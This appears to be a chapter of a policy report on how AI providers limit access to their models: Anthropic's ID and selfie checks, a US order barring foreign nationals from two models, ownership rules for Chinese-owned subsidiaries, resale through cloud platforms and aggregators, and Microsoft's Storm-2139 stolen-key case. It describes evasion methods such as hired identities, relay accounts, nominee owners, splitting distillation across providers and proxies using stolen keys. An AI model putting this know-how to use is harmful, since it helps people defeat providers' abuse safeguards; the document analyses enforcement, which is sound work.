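The same month it released the hidden marker, Anthropic began asking some users to verify their identity with a government ID and a live selfie. Two months later, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using two models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone.

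An ID check makes accounts more expensive for a relay to replace, but it reveals little about who uses an account afterwards or where they are. It is easiest to defend as an alternative to a ban for customers the provider already has good reason to suspect.

### What a selfie and a passport establish

Persona, an identity-checking company in San Francisco, runs the check for Anthropic. The user photographs a physical passport, driver's licence or identity card, and may also have to take a selfie. The system turns the selfie into a template of the face's geometry and matches it against the document, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026). Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs, according to its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*. A later version of the page adds a check for organisations,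 which must give their legal name, address and registration number.

Passing the ID check shows that a real person matched an apparently genuine document at that moment. This is useful against a merchant who opens hundreds of accounts in invented names. It doesn't establish who will write later requests, who pays for them, who employs the person in the photo or, if the document is a passport, where that person lives.

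If Anthropic asks the programmer in Chengdu to verify the account she opened in Toronto, her passport is real and should match her face, but Anthropic would still need other evidence to know that she is in China. If she uses a relay, the request for ID goes to whoever controls the relay's account, and she may never hear about it.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the ID check applies to "a small number of cases" with signs of fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. In June, Thariq Shihipar said it was for accounts that Anthropic had flagged but not banned, so that their owners could appeal. The help page describes a broader use that includes routine checks and access to certain features.

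Checking only a few accounts spares most honest users, but accounts that haven't attracted attention in some other way go unchecked. Qian mentions in her acknowledgements that she can still use Claude from mainland China without triggering the check.

### What OpenAI and Google ask for

Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) described Claude as the first major AI chatbot to introduce such a check. OpenAI had started asking business customers for ID a year earlier. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that organisations had to verify their identity to use advanced models through the API.

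OpenAI now has two checks, according to its *API Organization Verification*. One compares a business's details with official records, and the other matches an individual to an ID and, if OpenAI requests it, a selfie. Some products require both. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company also occasionally asks individual users for a government ID and makes no exceptions. Google's Gemini required no such check in April 2026, according to Help Net Security, though that may have changed since.

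A customer who fails OpenAI's organisation check keeps the access they already had, while a check at Anthropic can end with a closed account. However, OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and Anthropic's help page mentions no such limit. Under OpenAI's limit, a reseller with 500 verified accounts would need 500 different people.

OpenAI doesn't let its staff override a result by hand, which can leave honest customers unable to verify. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer describes verifying with a Taiwanese identity card. The card was in Chinese and the account was in English, so the system reported a mismatch and locked. The developer then changed the account to match the English name on a passport but couldn't try again, and support replied with what looked like automated messages.

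### The trade in verified identities

Qian argues that each new control creates a business in getting around it. Phone verification led to services that supply phone numbers, and checks on faces and documents have led to a trade in verified identities. Some sellers fake the documents and faces with AI. Others send agents to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit real people to complete the verification.

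The second method exposes the main weakness of an ID check. A real person shows their own genuine document and correctly passes, but the provider learns the name of someone who may never use the account.

The people who sell their faces take on most of the risk. Qian warns that a buyer can resell the same material for use in opening fraudulent bank accounts, inventing employment records or making deepfakes. The person named on the documents then faces the legal trouble and damage to their reputation. They may have agreed to one verification for a small payment, with no way of knowing what else the buyer would do with their face.

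Qian bases her account of the recruitment on informal conversations and desk research, and she doesn't estimate how many accounts it supplies. Her best-documented example is from a different industry. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, scanned people's irises to confirm that each user was a distinct person, and merchants in Cambodia and Kenya collected scans that sold for under $30. The example shows that people will sell a biometric identity cheaply, but not what a verified Claude account costs or whether Anthropic's check added much demand to a market that already served people trying to deceive banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

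### The cost of replacing a banned account

One reply to Qian is that a check can help even if people can get around it. If a relay has to pay someone for each verification, every ban costs it more.

The made-up relay account from earlier costs $20 and earns $5 a day. If the provider bans it after seven days, the operator has made a $15 profit. If the operator also had to pay $30 for a verified identity, using the Worldcoin price as a rough guide, the same ban would mean a $15 loss. The account would have to last ten days to break even instead of four.

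The effect is much smaller if the provider rarely asks for ID. If it checks one account in ten, the identity adds an average of $3 per account, and an operator can abandon any account that isn't worth the $30 for an identity. The check could help a relay if the provider trusted verified accounts more and left them open longer. At $5 a day, an account that lasted 20 days would earn the operator $50 after paying for the identity, compared with $15 for the unverified account that lasted a week.

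Anthropic doesn't seem to treat a successful check as permanent clearance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reported that one user passed a review on October 31, faced a second on November 12 and then lost the account. Repeated checks make it harder to run a relay, because the operator must find the same person again, but they also require honest customers to verify their identity twice.

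The extra cost would probably hurt small relays more than large laboratories. At $30 each, identities for the 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba would cost $750,000, or about 2.6 cents for each of the 28.8 million exchanges. A company of Alibaba's size could easily afford that. Finding 25,000 willing people might be harder than paying them, if the provider notices when the same person verifies more than one account.

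No published study measures how the check affected the price or supply of accounts. Qian found relays still selling Claude at about a tenth of the official price after the check began, but she doesn't compare prices before and after. The price of relayed tokens would be a poor measure because an operator can offset a higher cost by substituting a cheaper model. The price difference between verified and unverified accounts would be more informative.

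The timing of the Alibaba campaign suggests the ID rule had limited effect at first. *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), a comparison of two versions of the help page, dates the first version to April 13. By Anthropic's account, the campaign began nine days later, on April 22. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the campaign's accounts it asked for ID, so they may have passed the check or never faced it. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic had released no totals for checks or closures by November 12.

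### Complaints about Russian and Chinese passports

In October 2026, users began to report that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified with Russian documents. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) found the complaints on Reddit, X and Telegram. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one came from a paying subscriber in New Zealand, and that Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* reported that some users appealed without success even though they lived in countries where Claude is available.

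Anthropic's published policy concerns where people are and who controls their employer, so a rule barring people for Russian or Chinese citizenship alone would go beyond it. The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) explains that a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company is not barred for holding a Russian passport.

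The reports don't establish that Anthropic applied such a rule. UA.News mentions reports of people passing verification with Russian driver's licences, and EconoTimes says that some users kept using Claude after checks involving Chinese passports. People who lose an account are also much more likely to post about it than people who pass.

A ban could plausibly result from where the user opened the account rather than from their nationality. The April version of Anthropic's help page listed "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban after verification. A user who opened an account in Moscow and later moved to Auckland might fall under that rule. The current page mentions only repeated violations of Anthropic's policies or terms, so a banned user has less information about what to contest.

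### An order to bar every foreigner

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards.

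Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The order took effect immediately, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

A provider can block requests from a region by network address, but nothing in a request shows the user's nationality. A Canadian in Seattle and her American neighbour may have the same internet company, bank and area code. Anthropic had asked only a small number of users for ID, mostly people it already had some reason to doubt.

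Many of those IDs wouldn't have proved citizenship. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that driver's licences in most states don't show it and that foreigners on visas can get them. A US passport would prove it, but many Americans don't have one.

Business customers would have been even harder to check. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that compliance could extend to API calls, internal tools and automated agents, including those that foreign employees use indirectly. If a bank in Chicago sends 3,000 employees' requests through one API key, Anthropic can't separate an Indian engineer's requests from her American colleague's. The bank could identify its foreign employees itself, but Anthropic would have to trust the result.

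The episode shows that a provider can't sort existing users by nationality overnight, but it is weaker evidence about what a provider could do with time to prepare. With several months' notice, Anthropic might have managed a partial nationality check by collecting passports from individuals and written guarantees from businesses.

Kahn (2026) collected reactions to the order in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called it "simply cartoonish" that an administration willing to export advanced chips to China would keep Britons from using the best American models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic, saying it had described its product as a munition until the government believed it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

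### How the order ended

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of US organisations. Approving a short list of organisations is evidently much easier than sorting millions of users. Anthropic didn't say how those organisations should treat their foreign staff.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company for two weeks to analyse and approve the model (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic had trained a new classifier (an automated filter) that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

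In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. None of the commitments that Reuters quoted concerned nationality. The two sides resolved the dispute by changing the model's safeguards, without solving the problem of identifying foreign users.

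The order's security benefit is also doubtful, at least for Fable. Anthropic found that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit in the report, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If that is right, foreigners barred from Fable could have found most of the capability that alarmed officials in other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the government hasn't published its own evidence. The case for restricting Mythos was stronger because of its greater cyber capabilities, but only a few partners had access to it anyway.

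### Privacy against enforcement

Many users objected to the ID check from the start. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* (2026) described people cancelling subscriptions and calling the requirement a "dealbreaker". More objections followed in June, when Anthropic changed its privacy policy to cover the data it collects for verification. That change applies only to consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

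The objection is partly about Persona. The Next Web reports that a security incident exposed about 2,500 files linked to the company, though it isn't clear how sensitive they were. Gizmodo reports that researchers found Persona checking users' biometric data against government watchlists. Discord, a chat service, dropped its plan to use Persona after its users protested.

Anthropic replies that Persona holds the images, that Anthropic looks at them only when it needs to, such as for an appeal, and that neither company may use them for marketing. It also promises not to train its models on them. These limits reduce the risk of misuse, but the images could still leak, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may have to hand over data in response to valid legal demands. After a leak, customers could not replace their faces the way they can replace a stolen password or card. A large leak could also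 supply the identity trade that Qian describes.

Stricter enforcement makes the privacy problem worse, because a provider has to keep some record of everyone who has verified in order to stop one person from verifying 50 accounts. Storing a coded version of the document number instead of the face would be less intrusive, but it would miss a person who came back with a different document.

Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* discusses the check in the context of growing abuse by cybercriminals. A provider that responds to such abuse without any ID check will close more accounts. The best argument for the check is Shihipar's description of it as a route of appeal, because an honest customer whom Anthropic wrongly suspects may well prefer to spend five minutes verifying a passport than lose the account.

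The results of an ID check depend heavily on which customers are asked. For the hypothetical provider with a million accounts, the test for round-the-clock use flagged 8,000 resold accounts and 19,800 honest ones. Suppose the provider asks all of them for ID, and that 90% of the honest customers pass while half of the resold accounts pass with hired identities. The provider then closes 4,000 resold accounts and 1,980 honest ones. The other 17,820 honest customers keep their accounts but have to submit their documents and images of their faces. That is more than four honest customers for every resold account closed.

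If the provider first narrows the list with its independent test for shared payment details, it asks only 990 honest customers for ID. At the same pass rates, 891 of them have to hand over their documents to keep their access, and the other 99 lose their accounts. The provider also closes 2,800 resold accounts. It catches fewer resellers this way, but affects about 95% fewer honest customers.

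## Ownership checks on companies: foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups

A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba can open an account in its own name, pay with its own card and have a director pass an ID check, all without deceiving anyone. A provider that wants to block Alibaba has to find out who owns the subsidiary.

Checking a company's ownership is one of the easier checks if the customer gives its real name and has one clear majority owner, but it reveals much less about who uses the account afterwards. Among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, only Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned companies as a rule, and Chinese groups still found ways to reach Claude.

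### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic had noticed Chinese groups buying access through companies they had set up abroad. On September 4, 2025, it extended its regional restrictions to any company controlled by owners in an unsupported region, wherever the company operates. This includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. According to The Decoder, the rule took effect immediately and also covers customers who use Claude through a cloud platform.

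The word "includes" means that the 50% ownership threshold is only part of a broader test of control. A company that is 40% Chinese-owned could still fail that test if its Chinese shareholder appoints most of the directors. However, Anthropic doesn't define control, which is much harder to check than an ownership percentage.

The 50% rule depends on where the owner is headquartered. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are all incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so a rule based on place of incorporation would have missed their subsidiaries. But a start-up that moves its head office from Beijing to Singapore may fall outside the 50% rule while keeping the same founders and engineers. Companies often make such moves for ordinary commercial reasons. Fortune (2026) describes Singapore as a common first step abroad for companies of Chinese origin, so an office there isn't evidence of evasion.

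The rule also covers companies that few people would think of as Chinese. If a Chinese group bought a games studio in Los Angeles ten years ago, the studio can't provide Claude to its American programmers. Flagging these companies is correct under the rule, but many of them probably pose little risk.

An Anthropic executive put lost revenue from the company's ban on Chinese-owned entities in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A lawyer quoted by the Daily Tribune (2025) called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company. The Free Press Journal reported that in July 2026 Anthropic still described itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their foreign subsidiaries.

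### OpenAI's and Google's customers in Singapore

That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both providers confirmed it, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The Pentagon has put all three parent companies on its "1260H" list, which names companies it accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

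The sales were legal. American rules restricted access to a few frontier models, but they didn't stop providers from selling AI services to Chinese-owned companies in general, even those on the list. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API does not count as exporting it.

The sales also appear to have followed the two providers' own rules. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* includes Singapore and doesn't mention ownership. Google told the Financial Times that its AI tools are available in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that forbid distillation. Hong Kong isn't on OpenAI's list, although Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* gives the impression that OpenAI serves it.

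The table applies each provider's stated rules to a Singapore company that a Chinese group wholly owns.

| What the subsidiary does | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets its own staff in Singapore use the model | Breaks the rules | Allowed | Allowed |
| Passes access to colleagues in mainland China | Breaks the rules | Breaks the rules | Google's reply doesn't say |
| Uses the answers to train a competing model | Breaks the rules | Breaks the rules | Breaks the rules |

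OpenAI would find the second row hard to enforce. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business contract lets a customer's affiliates share its account, and their requests appear under the same organisational ID. An affiliate is any company that controls the customer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A parent company in Hangzhou is therefore an affiliate of its Singapore subsidiary, and only the rule on location bars the parent's staff from using the account. If the group sends everyone's requests through a gateway in Singapore, OpenAI sees a Singapore IP address for all of them.

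OpenAI's contract makes the customer liable for what its affiliates do, and the January 2026 version still includes this term, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. OpenAI can therefore hold the customer responsible for an affiliate's violation, but it has to discover the violation by other means.

OpenAI defended its policy by saying, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." It said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Chinese companies shouldn't have the most advanced models, no matter where they log in. OpenAI and McGuire disagree mainly about whether a provider can supervise a subsidiary well enough that its ownership doesn't matter.

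### The suspension of Alibaba-linked users

In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba after detecting suspected distillation, and reported the activity to the US government. It disclosed the suspension only after the Financial Times contacted it in July, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*.

The suspension supports McGuire's worry about Alibaba, though OpenAI only suspected distillation. It hasn't said whether the users belonged to the Singapore subsidiary or how much they collected before it stopped them. Tencent and Alibaba didn't answer the newspaper's questions, and Baidu declined to comment. Alibaba has asked an American court to remove it from the Pentagon's list, calling its inclusion "arbitrary and capricious".

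The case also gives OpenAI a partial defence. A provider that serves a subsidiary under its real name knows whose access to cut off and whom to report. Anthropic refused Alibaba as a customer and says it then had to find Alibaba's traffic in almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. But OpenAI may lose this advantage once it suspends a group's official account, because the group can then turn to relays too.

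Long before June 2026, there were public signs that Alibaba used OpenAI's models for training. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carried the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents in November. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller versions of Qwen, Alibaba's model. OpenAI's contract bans training competing models, and its narrow exceptions, such as for classifiers that the customer keeps to itself, don't seem to cover Qwen.

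Reading a corporate customer's research papers would be a useful addition to an ownership check, because it takes little effort and could reveal a purpose that the logs don't show. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a version of Qwen. No reasonable volume limit would flag a customer for collecting 5,000 answers.

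The papers are weaker evidence about access, because the Reuters findings don't show whose accounts the researchers used or whether any of the material came through a foreign subsidiary. A company that wanted to hide its purpose could also stop publishing. Some Chinese developers seem unsure where the limits are. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that developers had asked China's industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection for training.

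### Tracing an owner

An ownership check starts with the customer's legal name and registration number, which Anthropic's organisation check already asks for. Most countries keep a company registry, and many registries list shareholders. If a shareholder is a company, the provider looks it up in the registry of the country where it is incorporated. The provider repeats this step until it reaches individual people, a company headquartered in a barred region, or a company whose shares are so widely held that nobody controls it.

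Checking the ownership of a direct subsidiary of a well-known group may take a few minutes. Commercial databases combine many countries' records, so a provider could automate the easy cases. The hard cases involve places that don't publish shareholders, such as the Cayman Islands, so the provider has to ask the customer for documents. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use Claude. However, the provider may have no independent way to verify what the customer sends.

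A standard beneficial-owner check isn't enough on its own because it looks for individual people, commonly anyone who owns at least 25% of the company. A large listed group may have no such shareholder, so a check on its subsidiary could find no one. Anthropic's 50% figure applies to ownership by companies and depends on where they are headquartered, so the provider also has to record every company in the ownership chain.

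### When 60% of 60% counts as a majority

When a company is owned through a long chain of other companies, an ownership check has to include a way to count indirect stakes. Suppose a group in Hangzhou owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, and the holding company owns 60% of a software firm in Sydney that wants to use Claude. Investors in Singapore and Australia own the rest of both companies.

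One method multiplies the stakes:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

The Hangzhou group has a 36% economic interest in the software firm, which is below Anthropic's limit, so the firm could become a customer.

The other method follows control from company to company. The group owns a majority of the holding company and can normally decide how it votes. The holding company owns a majority of the software firm, so the group can control the firm. This method therefore counts the firm as owned by the group, and the firm is refused.

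Anthropic's announcement uses the phrase "directly or indirectly" but doesn't specify how to count indirect ownership. Anthropic's stated concern is control, which fits the second method much better. OpenAI's contract does specify a method, defining an affiliate by control, whether direct or through intermediaries. But OpenAI uses that definition to decide which companies may share an account, and it doesn't bar anyone for being Chinese-owned.

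Multiplying ownership percentages would also be easy to exploit. A group that sold 30% of its holding company and 30% of the customer would have a 49% interest in the customer but still control both companies.

The control method isn't always stricter, though. Suppose the Hangzhou group owns 49% of the holding company, which owns 90% of the software firm, and the group owns the other 10% of the firm directly. Multiplying the stakes gives the group 44.1% through the holding company, and its direct stake brings the total to 54.1%. If somebody else controls the holding company, only the direct 10% counts under the control method. To be strict, a provider could refuse customers that fail either test, but it would turn away more companies that no Chinese group controls.

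Several minority stakes can also add up to a majority. If two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30% of a customer, together they own 60%. Anthropic's text refers to ownership by "companies" in the plural, which suggests adding the stakes together, although this isn't explicit.

### What an ownership check misses

In early July 2026, the Financial Times reported that staff at two Chinese companies had been using Claude despite the rule. Ant, a payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts through its intranet, which is connected to its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, let engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, which they accessed through VPNs. Investing.com's *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) adds that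 these practices broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly not American or Chinese law.

An ownership check could have caught Ant's arrangement if the Singapore entity held the accounts in its own name. The report appeared ten months after the rule took effect, so Anthropic may not have checked existing customers thoroughly, or the account details may not have shown a link to Ant. Public reporting doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

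An ownership check would not have caught ByteDance's engineers, because they subscribed as individuals and ByteDance was never the customer. An ID check would not have shown who was paying, either. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was monitoring accounts for other signs, including the time zones on users' computers. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Anthropic has acknowledged its restrictions are hard to enforce.

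Ownership checks can also miss control by a minority shareholder. A Chinese investor with 30% of a company might have a veto over its budget or be its only important customer. Registries usually list shareholdings but not private agreements between shareholders, so a provider that relied on registries would apply the 50% threshold and largely ignore the broader test of control.

A Chinese group can avoid even the 50% threshold by using nominees, who hold shares in their own name for somebody else. If a lawyer in Singapore is the registered owner of a company but has agreed to follow a Hangzhou group's instructions, the registry lists a local owner. A provider might become suspicious if the same lawyer were the registered owner of 80 other companies, but many law firms provide this service to clients with legitimate reasons for privacy.

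Contractors can pass an ownership check without hiding anything. Suppose an independent software firm in Kuala Lumpur has no Chinese shareholders and writes code for a client in Shenzhen. The firm uses Claude in a supported country and sends the client only finished software. Anthropic's ownership rule doesn't cover this arrangement, because the client doesn't own the firm. If the client sends its own prompts through the firm's account, the firm is letting someone in an unsupported region use Claude, which Anthropic's terms forbid.

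The ownership records look the same in both cases, so the provider has to compare them with the usage logs. If a company with 60 employees sends as much code as 2,000 programmers would, the provider has good reason to ask who is using the account. The company may have an innocent explanation, such as a popular coding product built on Claude, and the provider can ask to see the product. The same comparison would work on a subsidiary that OpenAI serves openly, where the concern is that colleagues in mainland China are using the Singapore account.

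## Access through cloud platforms and aggregators

Comparing a customer's ownership with its usage requires records of both, and sometimes no single company has them. When a customer reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic decides who may use the model, but Amazon opens the account, sends the bill and receives the requests. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies applies there too, though Anthropic may not know who the customers are.

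A developer loses most of its ability to detect resale when another company serves its model. The evidence usually still exists, so the practical problem is getting whoever holds it to examine it. Sharing signals between companies would help against large campaigns, but a badly designed system would spread each company's mistakes to the others.

### Who holds the records

The table applies CNAS's analysis to three routes. "Provider" means whichever company runs the model, which may be its developer or a cloud platform.

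| Route | Prompts | Identity and network signals | Behaviour over time | Obstacle to sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | The platform sees them | The platform sees them | The platform sees its own customers' activity | Privacy promises to customers |
| Aggregator | The aggregator and the provider see them | The aggregator sees the customer's, the provider sees the aggregator's | The aggregator sees everything, each provider sees its share | The aggregator has no duty to share |
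| Routing software the customer runs | The customer and the provider see them | The provider sees the account and the server's address | The customer sees everything, each provider sees its share | No outside company has the full record |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have nearly complete information about the models they host, while the developer may have little or none. Google's cloud also serves Google's own Gemini models, making Google both developer and platform. CNAS warns that even within one company, the security, trust and sales teams may each have only part of the information.

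CNAS also doubts that cloud platforms have much reason to look for resold or proxied access, because they earn money from usage and don't depend on any particular model staying ahead. They also host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the companies that Anthropic accused in February. This argument is weaker for Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI and would lose something if a competitor copied OpenAI's models.

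A distiller can also split its work across providers. If it sends 30,000 similar prompts to the same GPT model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each company might see only 10,000. The relay networks described in Anthropic's February report spread their accounts across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds.

Contracts restrict resale on these platforms. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen keys, quotes a customer agreement that generally forbids customers to rent, lend or sublicense Microsoft's products. On Amazon's platform, a model may come with its developer's own licence terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. A customer can therefore break a developer's terms on a platform where only Amazon could detect the breach.

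### Amazon's changing rules for Claude

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Claude through its Bedrock service. The rules about who may see Bedrock customers' text changed at least twice in 2026.

Bedrock originally kept no prompts or answers. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that looked for harmful content, and says that AWS might share the classifiers' statistics with developers, but not the text. Those statistics would have been little help in detecting resale, because programmers using a relay rarely send requests that a filter for incitement to violence would flag.

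The release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9 brought a much more open arrangement. ConductAtlas recorded new service terms that day that let AWS send content and metadata to Anthropic for abuse detection, with the customer's consent. A week later, according to ConductAtlas, the terms changed again to let AWS notify Anthropic of metadata in requests to Anthropic's models. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* said that to use some models, customers had to let AWS share their data with the developer.

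Some customers disliked having to share data with Anthropic. In the Hacker News discussion *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, TomAnthony quoted a notice that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". One commenter asked what the danger was, given that Anthropic had promised not to train on the data. But training is only one possible worry. A hospital that has promised its patients to keep their records inside Amazon's cloud would break that promise by sharing them, whatever Anthropic did with them.

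By September, AWS had removed the sentence about transferring content and metadata to Anthropic, a change ConductAtlas also recorded. According to the current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all prompts and answers for Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and its staff may review flagged traffic, but Anthropic receives none of the text. This version covers Amazon's European cloud, and AWS notes that its services can vary by region.

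Anthropic keeps some control by requiring human review as a condition of access to these models and by deciding which Claude customers may have zero retention, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Large companies in Anthropic's safeguards programme are allowed zero retention on Bedrock until the end of 2026.

For older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains no text for abuse detection, whatever setting the customer chooses. If an investigator made a test purchase from a relay that used these models through Bedrock, AWS would therefore have no retained text to search for the test phrase. It would still know who paid for the account and how much the account used.

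For the newer models, Anthropic could give AWS a pattern to search for, and AWS could close the matching accounts without showing Anthropic any prompts. This would protect customers' privacy better than the June arrangement, but Anthropic would have to reveal some of its detection methods to AWS. AWS says it runs automated abuse detection on the stored text, but does not say whether developers supply the patterns.

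When AWS suspects a violation, it may email the account holder for an explanation, and it can suspend the account if the holder doesn't reply. The email could alert a company that a thief is using its account, but if a relay operator opened the account under a false name, it warns them that AWS is investigating.

### Aggregators and customers' own routers

An aggregator such as OpenRouter knows which customer sent each request, but it has less reason than a developer to investigate. CNAS points out that aggregators earn money by processing as many requests as possible and have no formal relationship with developers that would counter this incentive. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that AI companies themselves have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to access. Aggregators face the same trade-off, but misuse harms them less.

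OpenRouter offers a setting that sends requests only to models whose developers permit distillation. Customers have to turn it on, so it helps honest companies follow the rules but doesn't prevent deliberate violations.

The hashed user codes that OpenRouter passes on are more useful for detection, but how useful depends on whether an aggregator sends every provider the same code for a customer. If it did, two providers could match their records and discover that they were serving the same customer. Using a different code for each provider would prevent this and give the customer more privacy. Either way, if the aggregator's customer is itself a relay, the code may identify only the relay.

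Model developers could refuse to serve aggregators that don't supply a stable code and a verified country for each customer. CNAS expects aggregators to cooperate because their business depends on American models. The burden would fall partly on hobbyists and small developers, who often choose an aggregator because signing up is quick.

Some customers run the routing software themselves. As CNAS acknowledges, the software doesn't automatically hide the account or the server's address, so the provider can still identify a company that uses it under its own name. The software becomes a serious obstacle when someone combines it with bought accounts and a hidden address. CNAS calls the problem of identifying users "absolute" when customers run the software themselves, because the suspect controls the only complete records, but that seems too strong for the software alone. Banning the software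 would be pointless, since anyone can install another copy.

### Stolen keys at Microsoft

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that somebody was making prohibited images with API keys that belonged to customers of Azure OpenAI, its service for hosting OpenAI's models. Investigators found that thieves had taken keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft didn't know how the thieves had obtained every key, but programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves use automated tools to search for them.

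Microsoft calls the group behind the thefts Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) divides the group's members into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted the tools and sold access at different prices; and users. A user's request went to the group's proxy, which forwarded it to Microsoft with a stolen key. Users produced thousands of abusive images, including sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented.

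Content that broke Microsoft's rules exposed the operation, but the complaint also describes three users, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, who had gained access and did not appear to have made any such content. A proxy with only users like these might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024, the date given in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. By the time the case became public in January, Microsoft had cut off the group's access and added new safeguards, according to Masada's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*.

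The seizure also produced evidence. Members discussed the lawsuit on channels Microsoft was monitoring, and some blamed each other. Others posted the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers to accuse their associates, and one email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published the email but didn't confirm the number.

In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. According to its annual *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2025), the company traced the operation using open-source research and content provenance tools, which read information attached to an image about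 how it was made. In March 2025 it referred the case to the US Justice Department, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol.

The public results since then are modest. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases up to June 2026, mentions no arrest or judgment for Storm-2139, although it reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases. The claims against the four defendants are therefore still allegations. Microsoft says the seizure cut off the group's income, but it gives no figures for how much stolen access remained on sale. The lawsuit clearly disrupted one group, but it is less clear whether it deterred others.

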